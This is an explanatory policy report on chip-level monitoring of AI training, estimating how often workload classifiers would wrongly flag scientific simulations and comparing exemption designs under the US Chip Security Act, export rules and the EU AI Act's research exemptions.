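# Exemptions, allowlists and escalation procedures for scientific users under hardware-enabled AI governance

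## How chip-level monitoring could flag scientific work

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in or attached to an AI chip that verifies or enforces rules on the chip's use. HEMs attract interest because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips. Chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, because only a few companies make them and nobody can copy them over a network. Some proposals would have chips report when AI training is under way, and others would have them slow or stop it. Climate models, molecular simulations and other research programs run on the same chips, and their sensor readings can resemble those from AI training. As of December 2026, policing workloads on the chip remains a proposal. The closest US bill, which has not yet passed, concerns the location of chips rather than their workloads.

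Training means adjusting an AI model's numerical parameters over many passes through data until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. A simulation computes how a physical system such as the atmosphere changes over time, using equations that scientists wrote beforehand. Covered training is AI training that a rule aims to detect, report or restrict, and a rule may cover only some training. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that governance should concentrate on the handful of frontier developers, who typically train on more than 100,000 advanced chips, rather than on start-ups and academic researchers.

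Their report, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, describes several kinds of HEM. Chips could produce verifiable reports on a job, such as how much computing it used. Encrypted links between chips could show which chips work together and limit how many do. Chips could give evidence of their location. Under offline licensing, a chip would run only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. James Petrie, a co-author of that report, and other colleagues proposed a more general design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). It would place a secure processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, where the processor could inspect the chip's instructions and data traffic and block anything that broke a rule. Software updates could change the rules, for example by adding an exemption for climate models or a new restriction on machines that a laboratory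 already owns.

### From sensor reading to restriction

This hypothetical example combines steps that the proposals mostly describe separately. A university group rents 1,000 AI chips from a cloud provider and runs a climate model on them for three weeks.

Monitoring starts with telemetry, meaning readings of a chip's physical activity, such as power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The sensors may sit on the chip or on the cable that feeds the rack. Much of the appeal of telemetry is that a provider can monitor a customer's chips without seeing the customer's code or data. However, someone must then infer the kind of job from the readings.

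A program called a workload classifier makes that inference. It compares a stretch of readings, say ten minutes, with patterns from jobs whose type its developers knew, and attaches a label such as "training" or "simulation". If the label is "training" and the job looks large enough to matter, the classifier issues a flag, which is a report that the job appears to be covered training. A flag on the climate model would be wrong.

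The response to a flag depends largely on who receives it. The cloud provider knows the customer's name and can perhaps resolve the matter with a phone call. A regulator may see only a chip's serial number and a label, and would have to ask the provider who the customer is. A designer could also have the flag trigger a restriction automatically, without human review.

The restriction could be throttling, which means deliberately slowing a chip or its communication with other chips, or it could be a full stop. O'Gara and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could do this. A cap on interconnected chips would break the job into pieces too small to be useful, and an offline licence would halt the chips if the issuer declined to renew it. Even mild throttling can slow a simulation considerably. Each of the 1,000 chips computes one patch of the atmosphere and can't continue without its neighbours'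 results, so the job tends to run at the pace of its slowest chip. After a full stop, the group loses everything it has computed since it last saved the model's state, and may lose its place in the queue.

Attestation could shorten this path. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity, its software or the job it runs. If the chips could attest that they were running a particular published version of the climate model, the provider could compare that with what the group had declared and rely less on guesses from power readings. However, a signature on a general-purpose program that can run almost any code reveals little about the job, and any signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it.

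Most of this chain is still a research problem. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list classifying workloads, verifying them and enforcing limits on computing among the open problems. They describe many of the tools they catalogue as hypothetical and do not claim that solutions are feasible. They also warn that monitoring hardware could be used to "unreasonably surveil individuals using such hardware for legitimate purposes", a danger that would remain even if the tools worked.

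### Why a simulation can resemble training

Training and simulation both alternate between computation and communication. In each step of a training run, every chip computes on its share of the data, then the chips combine their results into one update. The run repeats this many thousands of times. In each step of a climate model, every chip advances its patch of the atmosphere by a few minutes, then the chips exchange values along the edges of the patches. Both workloads keep power draw high for days or weeks, produce regular bursts of traffic between chips, and pause now and then to save their state. Inference that answers users' requests is often easier to distinguish because its activity tends to rise and fall with demand.

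Scientific computing and AI training also overlap in their arithmetic, though the degree varies by program. Training consists mostly of dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies large tables of numbers with few zero entries. Programs that compute the electronic structure of molecules and materials also do a lot of this. Many climate and fluid-flow programs do not, and spend more of their time moving data in and out of memory, so a classifier with good memory readings may be able to distinguish them from training. Numerical precision can also help, because training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, while simulations have traditionally used 64. However, this difference is shrinking as scientists adopt lower precision to gain speed, and a power meter on the rack does not record precision directly.

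Some scientific work is AI training. If a group trains a neural network to forecast the weather, a classifier that labels the job as training is correct. Flagging the job is still a mistake if the rule covers only large general-purpose models. Better sensors would not help much, because the relevant difference is the model's purpose.

It may seem that a simple count of operations would avoid the whole problem. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs at most about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand of them running a simulation at that peak would need

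10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10<sup>4</sup> × 7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or about four and a half years. Few simulations come near that. The same chips training in 16-bit arithmetic, at a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, would get there in between nine and ten months.

A count with a high threshold would clear nearly all traditional simulations. But it would identify a training run only after the run had crossed the threshold, and a developer could stay below it by dividing the work among several sites. To identify training sooner, a regulator has to classify the job from hours or days of readings. Simulations that resemble training could then be flagged by mistake, and the classifier's error rate determines how many laboratories have to justify ordinary work.

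O'Gara and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips can likely have minimal impact on activities beyond AI, citing an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. This is persuasive for phones, cars and office computers, but much less so for science, because large research computers now use these chips. JUPITER, the European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, runs on Nvidia data-centre chips of the kind that AI developers buy. Their advice to aim rules at the frontier protects small academic users better than the rarity of the chips does, but it leaves the biggest scientific machines exposed to the rules.

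### What a protection can remove

Four protections recur in what follows.

- A **registered-facility exemption** gives relief from some or all controls for every chip at an approved site. A national weather centre could register once and then run its models without answering for each job.
- A **declared-workload allowlist** is a list of named programs or job types that may run without triggering action, provided that they match their declaration. The university group would name its climate model in advance, and the provider would check that the job behaves as declared.
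- An **escalation procedure** sets out the ordered steps, with time limits, between a flag and any restriction. A person would look at the flag and put questions to the group before anyone slowed the job.
- An **appeal** lets a user contest a restriction after the fact. If the appeal succeeds, the user gets access back and the record of the flag can be corrected.

The word "exemption" can refer to very different protections. One prevents measurement, so no sensor data about the job exists. Another allows measurement but not reporting, so the readings stay with the facility or the provider and no regulator sees them. A third prevents only automatic action, so the regulator still receives the flag, but the job runs at full speed until a person decides otherwise.

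Exemptions from measurement and exemptions from automatic action address different concerns. A drug company worried about its trade secrets gains little from a promise not to throttle its chips if the readings still leave the building. A forecasting centre with a deadline every six hours mainly needs its chips to keep running, and may not mind the readings at all. The regulator would generally rather give up automatic action, which slows its response somewhat, than measurement, because without measurement anyone who gained control of an exempt site could train models there undetected.

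Protections for scientific users differ in how much measurement, reporting and action they can remove. A registered-facility exemption could in principle switch off all three. An allowlist still needs measurement or attestation, because someone must check that the job matches its declaration. An escalation procedure leaves measurement and reporting in place but holds back the restriction, while an appeal comes too late to prevent any of the three. O'Gara and colleagues ask for guardrails on how third parties may access information and act on it, and an exemption needs to specify both.

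### The position in December 2026

The US Chip Security Act has attracted most of the recent attention. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. On 4 December, Maggie Eastland reported in *Business Standard* that congressional leaders had cleared the Act for the final version of the annual defence bill. Her unnamed sources said that it had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

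*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains the full text of the Act as the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered it in June, as an addition to the defence bill. The final wording may differ. The June text would give the Commerce Department a year to require that advanced data-centre chips sent abroad carry a "chip security mechanism", which must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern. The mechanism could be a location check, in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, or an on-site inventory. The text does not require chips to report what they compute. Its requirements apply only to chips outside the United States, so they would cover a foreign university but not an American laboratory using the same chips.

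Under a clause on interpretation, nothing in the Act directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but the clause does not forbid such mechanisms either.

The June text also requires a study of enhancements, due within two years of enactment and then annually for three years, and the department could afterwards make the enhancements compulsory for exports. If workload monitoring ever entered this law, it would probably be through this study. In the 2025 bill text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, one stated purpose of the study was to "prevent, hinder, and detect the unauthorized use" of chips. The purposes listed in the June 2026 text centre on diversion, smuggling and compliance with export law. The phrase "unauthorized use" still appears in the list of methods the study must examine,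 but the text does not define it. It could be read broadly enough to cover workload checks, though the stated purposes give that reading little support.

The Act contains a small precedent for handling errors. Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it must take into account a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A Reuters explainer carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes this reporting as a duty on chipmakers, but the June text lets the department decide whether to require it. Either way, Congress has recognised that a failed check may mean a broken mechanism rather than a smuggled chip, and the same allowance should apply when a simulation is wrongly flagged.

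Ahead of legislation, Nvidia announced on 30 November that some AI cloud companies outside the US would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming the identity and location of their chips. The company says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties.

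TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as a program on the provider's servers that collects telemetry and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, but cannot change anything on the servers. On the two newest generations of chip, it also provides cryptographic attestation that the components are genuine and their configuration is intact. The first step of the hypothetical chain, sending readings to an outside party, is therefore already in commercial use. The tool's stated aim is to establish identity and location, and a workload classifier would be a further step.

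The nearest rule in force relies on customer records. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop firms from getting round export restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's peak arithmetic performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s.

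What the customer computes matters under this rule only in marginal cases. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed to use remote access to train or supply models for the restricted entities. The Vanguard USA reports an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops. Data centres would presumably have to establish this use-based exemption from what they know of their customers, since the rule's checks rely on ownership records and enquiries, not telemetry.

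## Estimating how many scientific jobs would be wrongly flagged

Two experiments published in 2026 measured how well a workload classifier can distinguish AI training from other work. The error rates they found allow a rough estimate of how many wrong flags a computing centre would receive in a month. It is rough because neither experiment included a scientific job running on more than one server. The estimate also depends heavily on what share of the centre's jobs are covered training.

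### What the experiments measured

The larger experiment used readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine quantities once a second from each graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. The nine included power draw, temperature, memory in use, clock speeds and traffic to and from the host computer. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the job, so a cloud provider could do it continuously. The experiment had 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work.

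The researchers cut each run into half-minute windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds. For each window they calculated 166 statistics, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, then labelled the window as training or not training. They tested it only on runs it had not learned from. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate).

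The false-positive rate matters most to scientists, but the 3.06% figure pools scientific computing with inference and everything else that isn't training. Only 65 of the 537 non-training runs were scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies attracting one another. Another 34 were idle GPUs. If the windows divide in the same proportions as the runs, science supplies about 12% of them. The false-positive rate for science could then be anywhere from zero to about 25%, which is the rate if every misclassified window were scientific (3.06 ÷ 12.1 ≈ 25%).

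The tests were also limited to a single node, meaning one server with 8 GPUs. The climate model in the earlier example, on 1,000 chips, would occupy 125 such nodes.

The pooled rate of 3.06% may be too high for familiar work. Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on ordinary runs that used GPU models included in the classifier's training data. The pooled rate may be higher because the data include 421 runs of deliberately disguised training, and a classifier that learns to catch those will tend to wrongly flag more honest work.

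The classifier is less accurate on unfamiliar programs. When the researchers tested it on ordinary workloads, leaving each one out of the training data in turn, its average accuracy was 97.6%. They had roughly 90 ordinary workloads, so the classifier could have made slight errors on many of them or misclassified two completely. A national computing centre runs many programs that no classifier has been trained on.

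The second experiment measured electric current from outside the chip, so an inspector with their own probe would not have to trust readings from the chip's operator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They recorded 930 traces of ordinary workloads, covering 17 openly available language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads.

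Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which draws less power than the computation around it and has its own pattern of fluctuations.

Of the 25 non-AI workloads, one was an idle GPU and most were small kernels, single operations such as sorting numbers, copying memory or multiplying matrices, repeated in a loop. A full scientific application combines many such operations and pauses between them to exchange data or write to disk. Those pauses could also produce brief dips in power, and the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would mistake them for training. The 97% accuracy also reflects every type of misclassification among the three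 classes, so it can't be used as a false-positive rate. The calculation below therefore uses the figures from Rahman and Tajdari.

### The base case: 20,000 jobs a month

Assume that a centre runs 20,000 jobs a month and that 200 of them are covered training. Assume also that the classifier gives one verdict per job, at the published rates. Then, in an average month:

- right flags: 0.989 × 200 ≈ 198
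- wrong flags: 0.0306 × 19,800 ≈ 606
- precision: 198 ÷ (198 + 606) ≈ 25%

Three in four flags at this imaginary centre would be wrong, even though Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4% in their own data. Precision falls because training made up 62% of their runs but makes up only 1% of the centre's jobs. Even a small error rate on the other 99% therefore produces more flags than the training does.

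| Covered training runs among 20,000 jobs | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,978 | 551 | 78% |
| 200 | 198 | 606 | 25% |
| 20 | 20 | 611 | 3% |

From row to row, the number of correct flags changes while the number of wrong flags stays almost the same. The bottom row may be the most realistic for a purely scientific centre, and may even overstate the number of covered runs there. If a rule covered only frontier developers, as O'Gara and colleagues advise, most scientific centres would have no covered runs, so every flag would be wrong.

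To reach a precision of 90% with 200 covered runs, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, or one honest job in 900. Raising the threshold for a flag could achieve part of that reduction. The classifier estimates the probability that a window is training, and whoever runs it chooses how high that probability must be to trigger a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud provider to choose a high threshold, to avoid bothering customers, and a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low one and accept more wrong flags. The burden on scientists could therefore vary greatly depending on who sets the threshold.

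Records from real machines suggest that 20,000 jobs is a moderate assumption. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) counted 75,703 GPU jobs in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer for open science, after excluding staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used the GPUs. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) used records of 331,640 jobs from 2024, or about 27,600 a month, on Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The records cover only jobs that ran on more than one node under the laboratory's two main allocation programmes.

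Counts can be far higher if a job is defined loosely. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) records 7,088,836 jobs from 1,611 users of a Harvard cluster in less than four weeks, much of it work for ordinary processors rather than GPUs. That total separately counts every task in a job array, which is a batch of similar runs that a user submits together. Misclassifying an array of 1,000 simulations would produce one wrong flag if the array counts as one job, but 1,000 if each simulation counts separately. A rule has to define a job before anyone can budget for reviewing flags.

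The base case leaves out scientists who train AI models. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports that SURF Lisa, a Dutch national computing centre, ran an average of 618 machine-learning jobs and 4,522 other jobs a day in 2022. Many of the machine-learning jobs presumably trained models too small for a rule to cover. The classifier would flag 98.9% of such jobs (its recall), compared with 3.06% of other jobs.

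If 1,000 of the 20,000 jobs were small research training runs, they would add 989 wrong flags to the roughly 575 from the remaining honest work, and precision would fall to 11%.

A filter on job size would remove most of these extra flags. Chu and colleagues found that 99.6% of machine-learning jobs at SURF Lisa used a single node, and on Perlmutter 85% of all GPU jobs did. A centre could ignore single-node jobs, since one node is far too small for the training that most proposals target. If the centre in the base case had Perlmutter's mix of job sizes, about 3,000 jobs would remain. Assuming these include all 200 covered runs and no research training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 86 jobs, and its precision would rise to 70%.

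This is a large gain from information that every job scheduler already has. However, the remaining wrong flags would all be on multi-node simulations. Neither experiment measured an error rate for these jobs, so the 3.06% used for them is a placeholder.

### From windows to whole jobs

The published false-positive rate applies to half-minute windows, whereas the base case applies it to jobs. The difference is large, because a job that runs for an hour contains 120 separate half-minute windows, each of which is a chance for error. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one wrong flag in that hour would be

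1 − (1 − 0.0306)<sup>120</sup> ≈ 0.98.

A centre that acted on any single flagged window would flag nearly every job lasting an hour or more. Multi-node jobs on Perlmutter typically run for one to three hours, according to Cankur and colleagues. The three-week climate run would contain about 60,000 windows.

The centre could reduce wrong flags by reacting only to repeated detections, for example when at least 12 of the 120 windows look like training. If errors were independent, this rule would wrongly flag about one scientific job in 3,000. If every job also lasted an hour, the base case would produce about 7 wrong flags a month instead of 606. Genuine training would still trigger the rule almost every time, because the classifier recognises nearly 99% of its windows.

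This remedy works for random errors, but not for a program that the classifier misreads every time. If 3% of honest jobs looked like training from start to finish and the rest never did, the window-level rate would be about the same as before, so the published figure is consistent with either kind of error. But in that case roughly 600 jobs would still be flagged, however many windows the centre required.

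At least some of the errors seem to be persistent. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows ranging from 15 seconds to two minutes. If passing noise caused most of the errors, longer windows should have averaged much of it away. The flat result suggests, but doesn't prove, that some runs are difficult throughout.

*Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a scientific job resembles AI training can depend on the program it runs. The study grouped 18 workloads by how often and how far their power draw rose towards or beyond the GPU's rated limit. Training of the language model LLaMA2 fell into the same group as two scientific programs that use machine learning, DeePMD for molecular motion and OpenFold for protein structure. The molecular simulator LAMMPS fell into a different group, together with AI inference. LULESH, a conventional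 fluid simulation, could fall into either group depending on its input size.

Minos is a tool for managing power, not a training detector. It groups programs only by the heights of their power surges, so a classifier that also uses timing might separate these programs easily. Even so, the result for LULESH suggests that testing a program once, on one input, may not show how the classifier will treat it later.

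Additional readings could remove some persistent errors. Cankur and colleagues used counters that show which arithmetic units a GPU is using, and found that 44% of Perlmutter's GPU jobs used only the units for 64-bit numbers, which AI training rarely needs. A classifier with access to these counters could probably clear those jobs quickly. The nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment do not include them, though Perlmutter already records them every 10 seconds.

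A counter showing tensor-core activity is poor evidence of training on its own. Tensor cores are circuits for multiplying matrices, and although people associate them with AI, 18% of the Perlmutter jobs used them together with the 64-bit units.

Random errors would spread 606 flags thinly over a centre's users, while persistent errors would concentrate them on the users whose programs are misread. A laboratory that runs one such program 50 times a month would receive 50 flags, and would have to give the same explanation each time unless the centre kept a record of the first answer.

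### What a wrong flag costs

A wrong flag does the least harm when a member of staff reads and dismisses it. Even then, if each took an hour to resolve, 606 of them would occupy nearly four people full time. Reviewers who find that three flags in four are wrong may also start to dismiss them without looking, which would weaken the control for everyone.

Stopping a job wastes the computing done since its last save. Computing centres measure this in node-hours (one node working for one hour). Graziani and colleagues calculated how often a job should save, given how often Frontier's nodes fail. For a job on 2,000 nodes, the best interval is about an hour, in which the job does 1,925 node-hours of computing. A stop just before the next save would waste nearly all of that, equivalent to about 12 minutes of the entire machine. A stop at a random moment would waste about half on average. Restarting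 would take roughly another 38 node-hours. If the same job saved only every five hours, a stop could waste up to 10,000 node-hours.

If the job could save its state before it stopped, it would lose only the time needed to write and reload the data, about 75 node-hours in this example. A short warning would therefore prevent most of the loss, which affects when a centre should throttle or stop a flagged job.

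Most wrong flags would waste far less computing time than this. Single-node jobs on Perlmutter last about 55 minutes on average, so stopping one typically wastes less than a node-hour. The total loss would depend mainly on whether a few of the largest jobs were flagged.

Restricting only some of a job's nodes may be no less disruptive than restricting all of them. Graziani and colleagues point out that a fluid simulation or an Earth-system model cannot continue after losing part of its domain and has to return to its last saved state. Some AI training can drop the lost node's share of the current batch of data and carry on. A partial restriction could therefore do more harm to a wrongly flagged simulation than to the training run the rule is meant to catch.

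Stopping a job also delays it, because the job usually has to queue again. At SURF Lisa, jobs other than machine learning waited 4.2 hours on average, although half of them waited less than 12 minutes. A few hours hardly matter for many projects, but for a forecasting centre with a six-hourly deadline, a late forecast has lost most of its value, even if the node-hours are refunded.

A wrong flag can also force a group to disclose unpublished work, so the privacy that telemetry offers may last only until the first flag. To clear its name, the group has to explain what it was running, and the most convincing evidence is often the program and its input files. Those may contain a new method that a rival could publish first, or the structure of a molecule that a company has not yet patented. The centre cannot undo the disclosure, even if it refunds the node-hours. The harm depends on who reviews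 the flag. Staff at the centre may already have access to the files under a confidentiality agreement, whereas an outside regulator would be seeing them for the first time.

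## Defining exempt research by its purpose: the EU AI Act

Even a perfect classifier would flag a group that trains a weather-forecasting network, so a rule that spares such work must exempt it based on its purpose. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains such an exemption for scientific research, and lawyers have examined its wording closely.

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models rather than chips or computing. Most of its duties fall on providers, the people or organisations that develop a system or model and then supply it or start using it. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models, such as GPT, and to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, policing or medical devices. Duties for high-risk systems include managing risks for as long as the system exists and documenting data and design choices (Wernick and Meding, 2025, *EU AI Act's Research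 Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*). Fines can reach €15 million, or €35 million for practices that the Act bans. Few research groups have the staff or money to comply, so it matters a lot whether the exemption covers them.

### The text and its status

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to an AI system or model, or to anything it produces, if its developer built it "specifically" for scientific research and development and put it into service for that "sole purpose".

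Article 2(8) instead excludes research, testing and development, including commercial product research, until someone places the resulting system or model on the market or puts it into service. As Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It would therefore not cover a trial of a diagnostic system on hospital patients, even at an early stage of development.

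Recital 25 gives the reasons for both provisions. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but are not themselves binding. According to the 2024 text in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act, the law should "respect freedom of science" and should not undermine research. Under the same recital, any other AI system that researchers use remains subject to the Act. For example, a commercial chatbot is still covered when a chemist uses it to plan an experiment.

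The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). High-risk duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The quotations from Article 2 here use the 2024 wording. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments and is the better starting point for anyone borrowing from Article 2.

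There is still little official guidance. Wernick and Meding report that when the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in late 2025, it recognised the need for guidelines on both provisions, mainly because of medical research. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) listed the research exemptions among the points stakeholders wanted clarified. No such guidelines appear to have been published by December, and Wernick and Meding note that there is no case law.

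### How the wording limits the exemption

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, takes the word **"specifically"** in Article 2(6) to mean that the developer must have built the model or system for science in particular. A protein-folding network built for a biology project qualifies easily. A general-purpose language model does not, even if a laboratory uses it only for science. The answer is less clear when a laboratory builds a system solely for planning experiments around a general-purpose model. Because the article refers to AI systems "or" models, Pistillo leaves open whether the system could be exempt even though the model inside it is not.

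Pistillo reads "sole purpose" to mean that scientific research must be the only reason both for developing the model and for using it. A university model intended both for a journal article and for a start-up company would fail this test. Wernick and Meding add that researchers who partner with companies can hardly foresee when their work stops being purely scientific.

Recital 109 is broader and exempts people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties on providers, so scientific use alone might be enough to qualify. But Pistillo argues that under EU case law a recital cannot override the article it accompanies.

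The Act defines **"putting into service"** as supplying a system for first use, either directly to a user or for the developer's own use in the EU. A laboratory that uses its own model, or hands it directly to a research partner, can therefore stay within the exemption. Publishing a model is riskier, because Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service, and Wernick and Meding argue that posting a model on a site such as Hugging Face can amount to placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The main machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their models, so ordinary scientific practice could take a model outside the exemption. The Act's separate exclusion for open-source systems gives only limited help, because it does not cover high-risk ones.

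Much of this argument depends on whether publication is a "commercial activity", since the Act's definition of making something available on the market requires one. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules leaves this to case-by-case judgement, based on factors such as the regularity of supply and the supplier's intentions. Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading that includes universities, partly because a narrow one would leave public bodies outside a law that is clearly meant to cover them.

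That reason is not fully convincing. A public body that uses AI would still come under the Act by putting a system into service, which requires no commercial activity. A university that posts a model once, for free alongside a paper, can reasonably argue that it is not engaged in commerce.

### Company models and academic freedom

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is concerned about companies using their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. One of his worries is that companies will use such models to develop still more capable ones. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier summary of the same analysis, concludes that the Act arguably applies as soon as a company puts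 a system to use, even if only its own staff have access, unless the sole purpose is scientific research.

This reading depends on distinguishing scientific research from the "product-oriented" research that Recital 25 treats separately, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates the two by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, whereas product research may extend to a pilot plant or full production. By analogy, training a small model to have a known flaw so that researchers can study it would be scientific, while finding ways to use a company's GPUs more efficiently would be product-oriented.

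The analogy is weak on scale, since neither Article 2(6) nor Recital 25 mentions size, and Pistillo himself cites the Large Hadron Collider as an example of large-scale pure science. A distinction based on purpose fits the text better but is hard to apply, because a company may later build a general discovery about learning into its next product.

Several legal scholars doubt that the exemption can work. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, call it ambiguous and object that it relies on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research, when much AI research now involves both universities and companies. They cite a 2023 chapter by the legal scholar Liane Colonna, who asks in its title whether the exemption is a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", meaning arranging one's affairs to escape a rule. A company might pay a university laboratory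 to develop its model and call the work research until the product was ready. A strict "sole purpose" test makes this harder, but it also excludes honest collaborations from the exemption.

The argument for reading the Act's research exclusions generously starts from freedom of science, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. If the Act must respect that freedom, its failure to mention publication should not count against researchers. Wernick and Meding reject this argument because lawmakers already protected science through the exclusions and left publication out of them. They also quote a more relaxed reading by the legal scholar Mantelero, who considers the Act "largely not applicable to research activities".

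Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely target for enforcement. They worry more that cautious university lawyers will block publication. They put the probability that the Act will influence research above 50%, a judgement based on experience with EU data protection law.

The Commission could address both concerns, because Pistillo's is about models that companies keep to themselves and Wernick and Meding's is about models that academics publish. It could confirm that publishing a model with a scientific paper does not end the exemption, and still apply the Act to a company's internal tools.

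### Three cases under the Act and under a chip-level rule

A climate simulation that contains no AI is outside the Act and needs no exemption from it. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and Commission guidelines that Pistillo cites also treat model training as something all AI systems require. Scientists wrote the climate model's equations, and no part of it comes from training. The simulation would still be outside the Act if an insurance company ran it for profit.

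A chip-level rule could still apply to the climate simulation, because the rule would act on a classifier's label, which may be wrong. An exemption copied from Article 2(6) would not help, since it protects AI systems developed for science, and the climate model is not an AI system. The group needs to show that its job is not training, which does not depend on the job's purpose. A chip-level rule should therefore allow non-AI computing for any purpose. Otherwise, an aircraft maker simulating the airflow over a new wing would have no grounds to contest a wrong flag, because its work is product development.

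Suppose university biologists train a model to predict how proteins bind, use it in their own research for two years, and then license it to a drug company. Article 2(8) exempts the training, and Article 2(6) exempts the two years of use if they built the model solely for research. The exemption ends when they license the model because, as Bizzaro and Napolitano explain, the Act applies to products that a research institution sells, licenses or passes to outside users.

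The practical burden may still be small, because a model for drug discovery is probably neither high-risk nor general-purpose. If the company later built it into a diagnostic device, the high-risk duties could apply, but according to Wernick and Meding, the university would not be liable for a change of purpose that the company made.

The exemption could also depend on when the group decided to license its model. If the original grant application promised a commercial spin-off, research was arguably never the sole purpose, and the two years of in-house use would lose their exemption too. Bizzaro and Napolitano also ask whether anyone must check a licensed model for compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Recital 25 suggests that the duties begin at release, but a group that may license its model one day still has good reason to keep records of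 its training data.

The Act can apply from the date of the licence because it governs what people do with finished models. A chip-level rule acts during training, in this case two years before the licence, so it could no longer slow the job once the purpose changed. The exemption would have to depend on the purpose at the time of training, with a duty to report any later change.

If a company trains a large language model that it doesn't plan to release, Article 2(8) covers at least some of the work, though Pistillo notes that it is unclear whether every stage of training counts. Once staff start using the model, whether it is exempt depends on what they use it for. If they only study how it represents information, Article 2(6) would exempt it even on Pistillo's narrow reading, provided that the company built it for that purpose. If they also use it to write code for the next product, the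 exemption no longer applies because the model's purpose is mixed.

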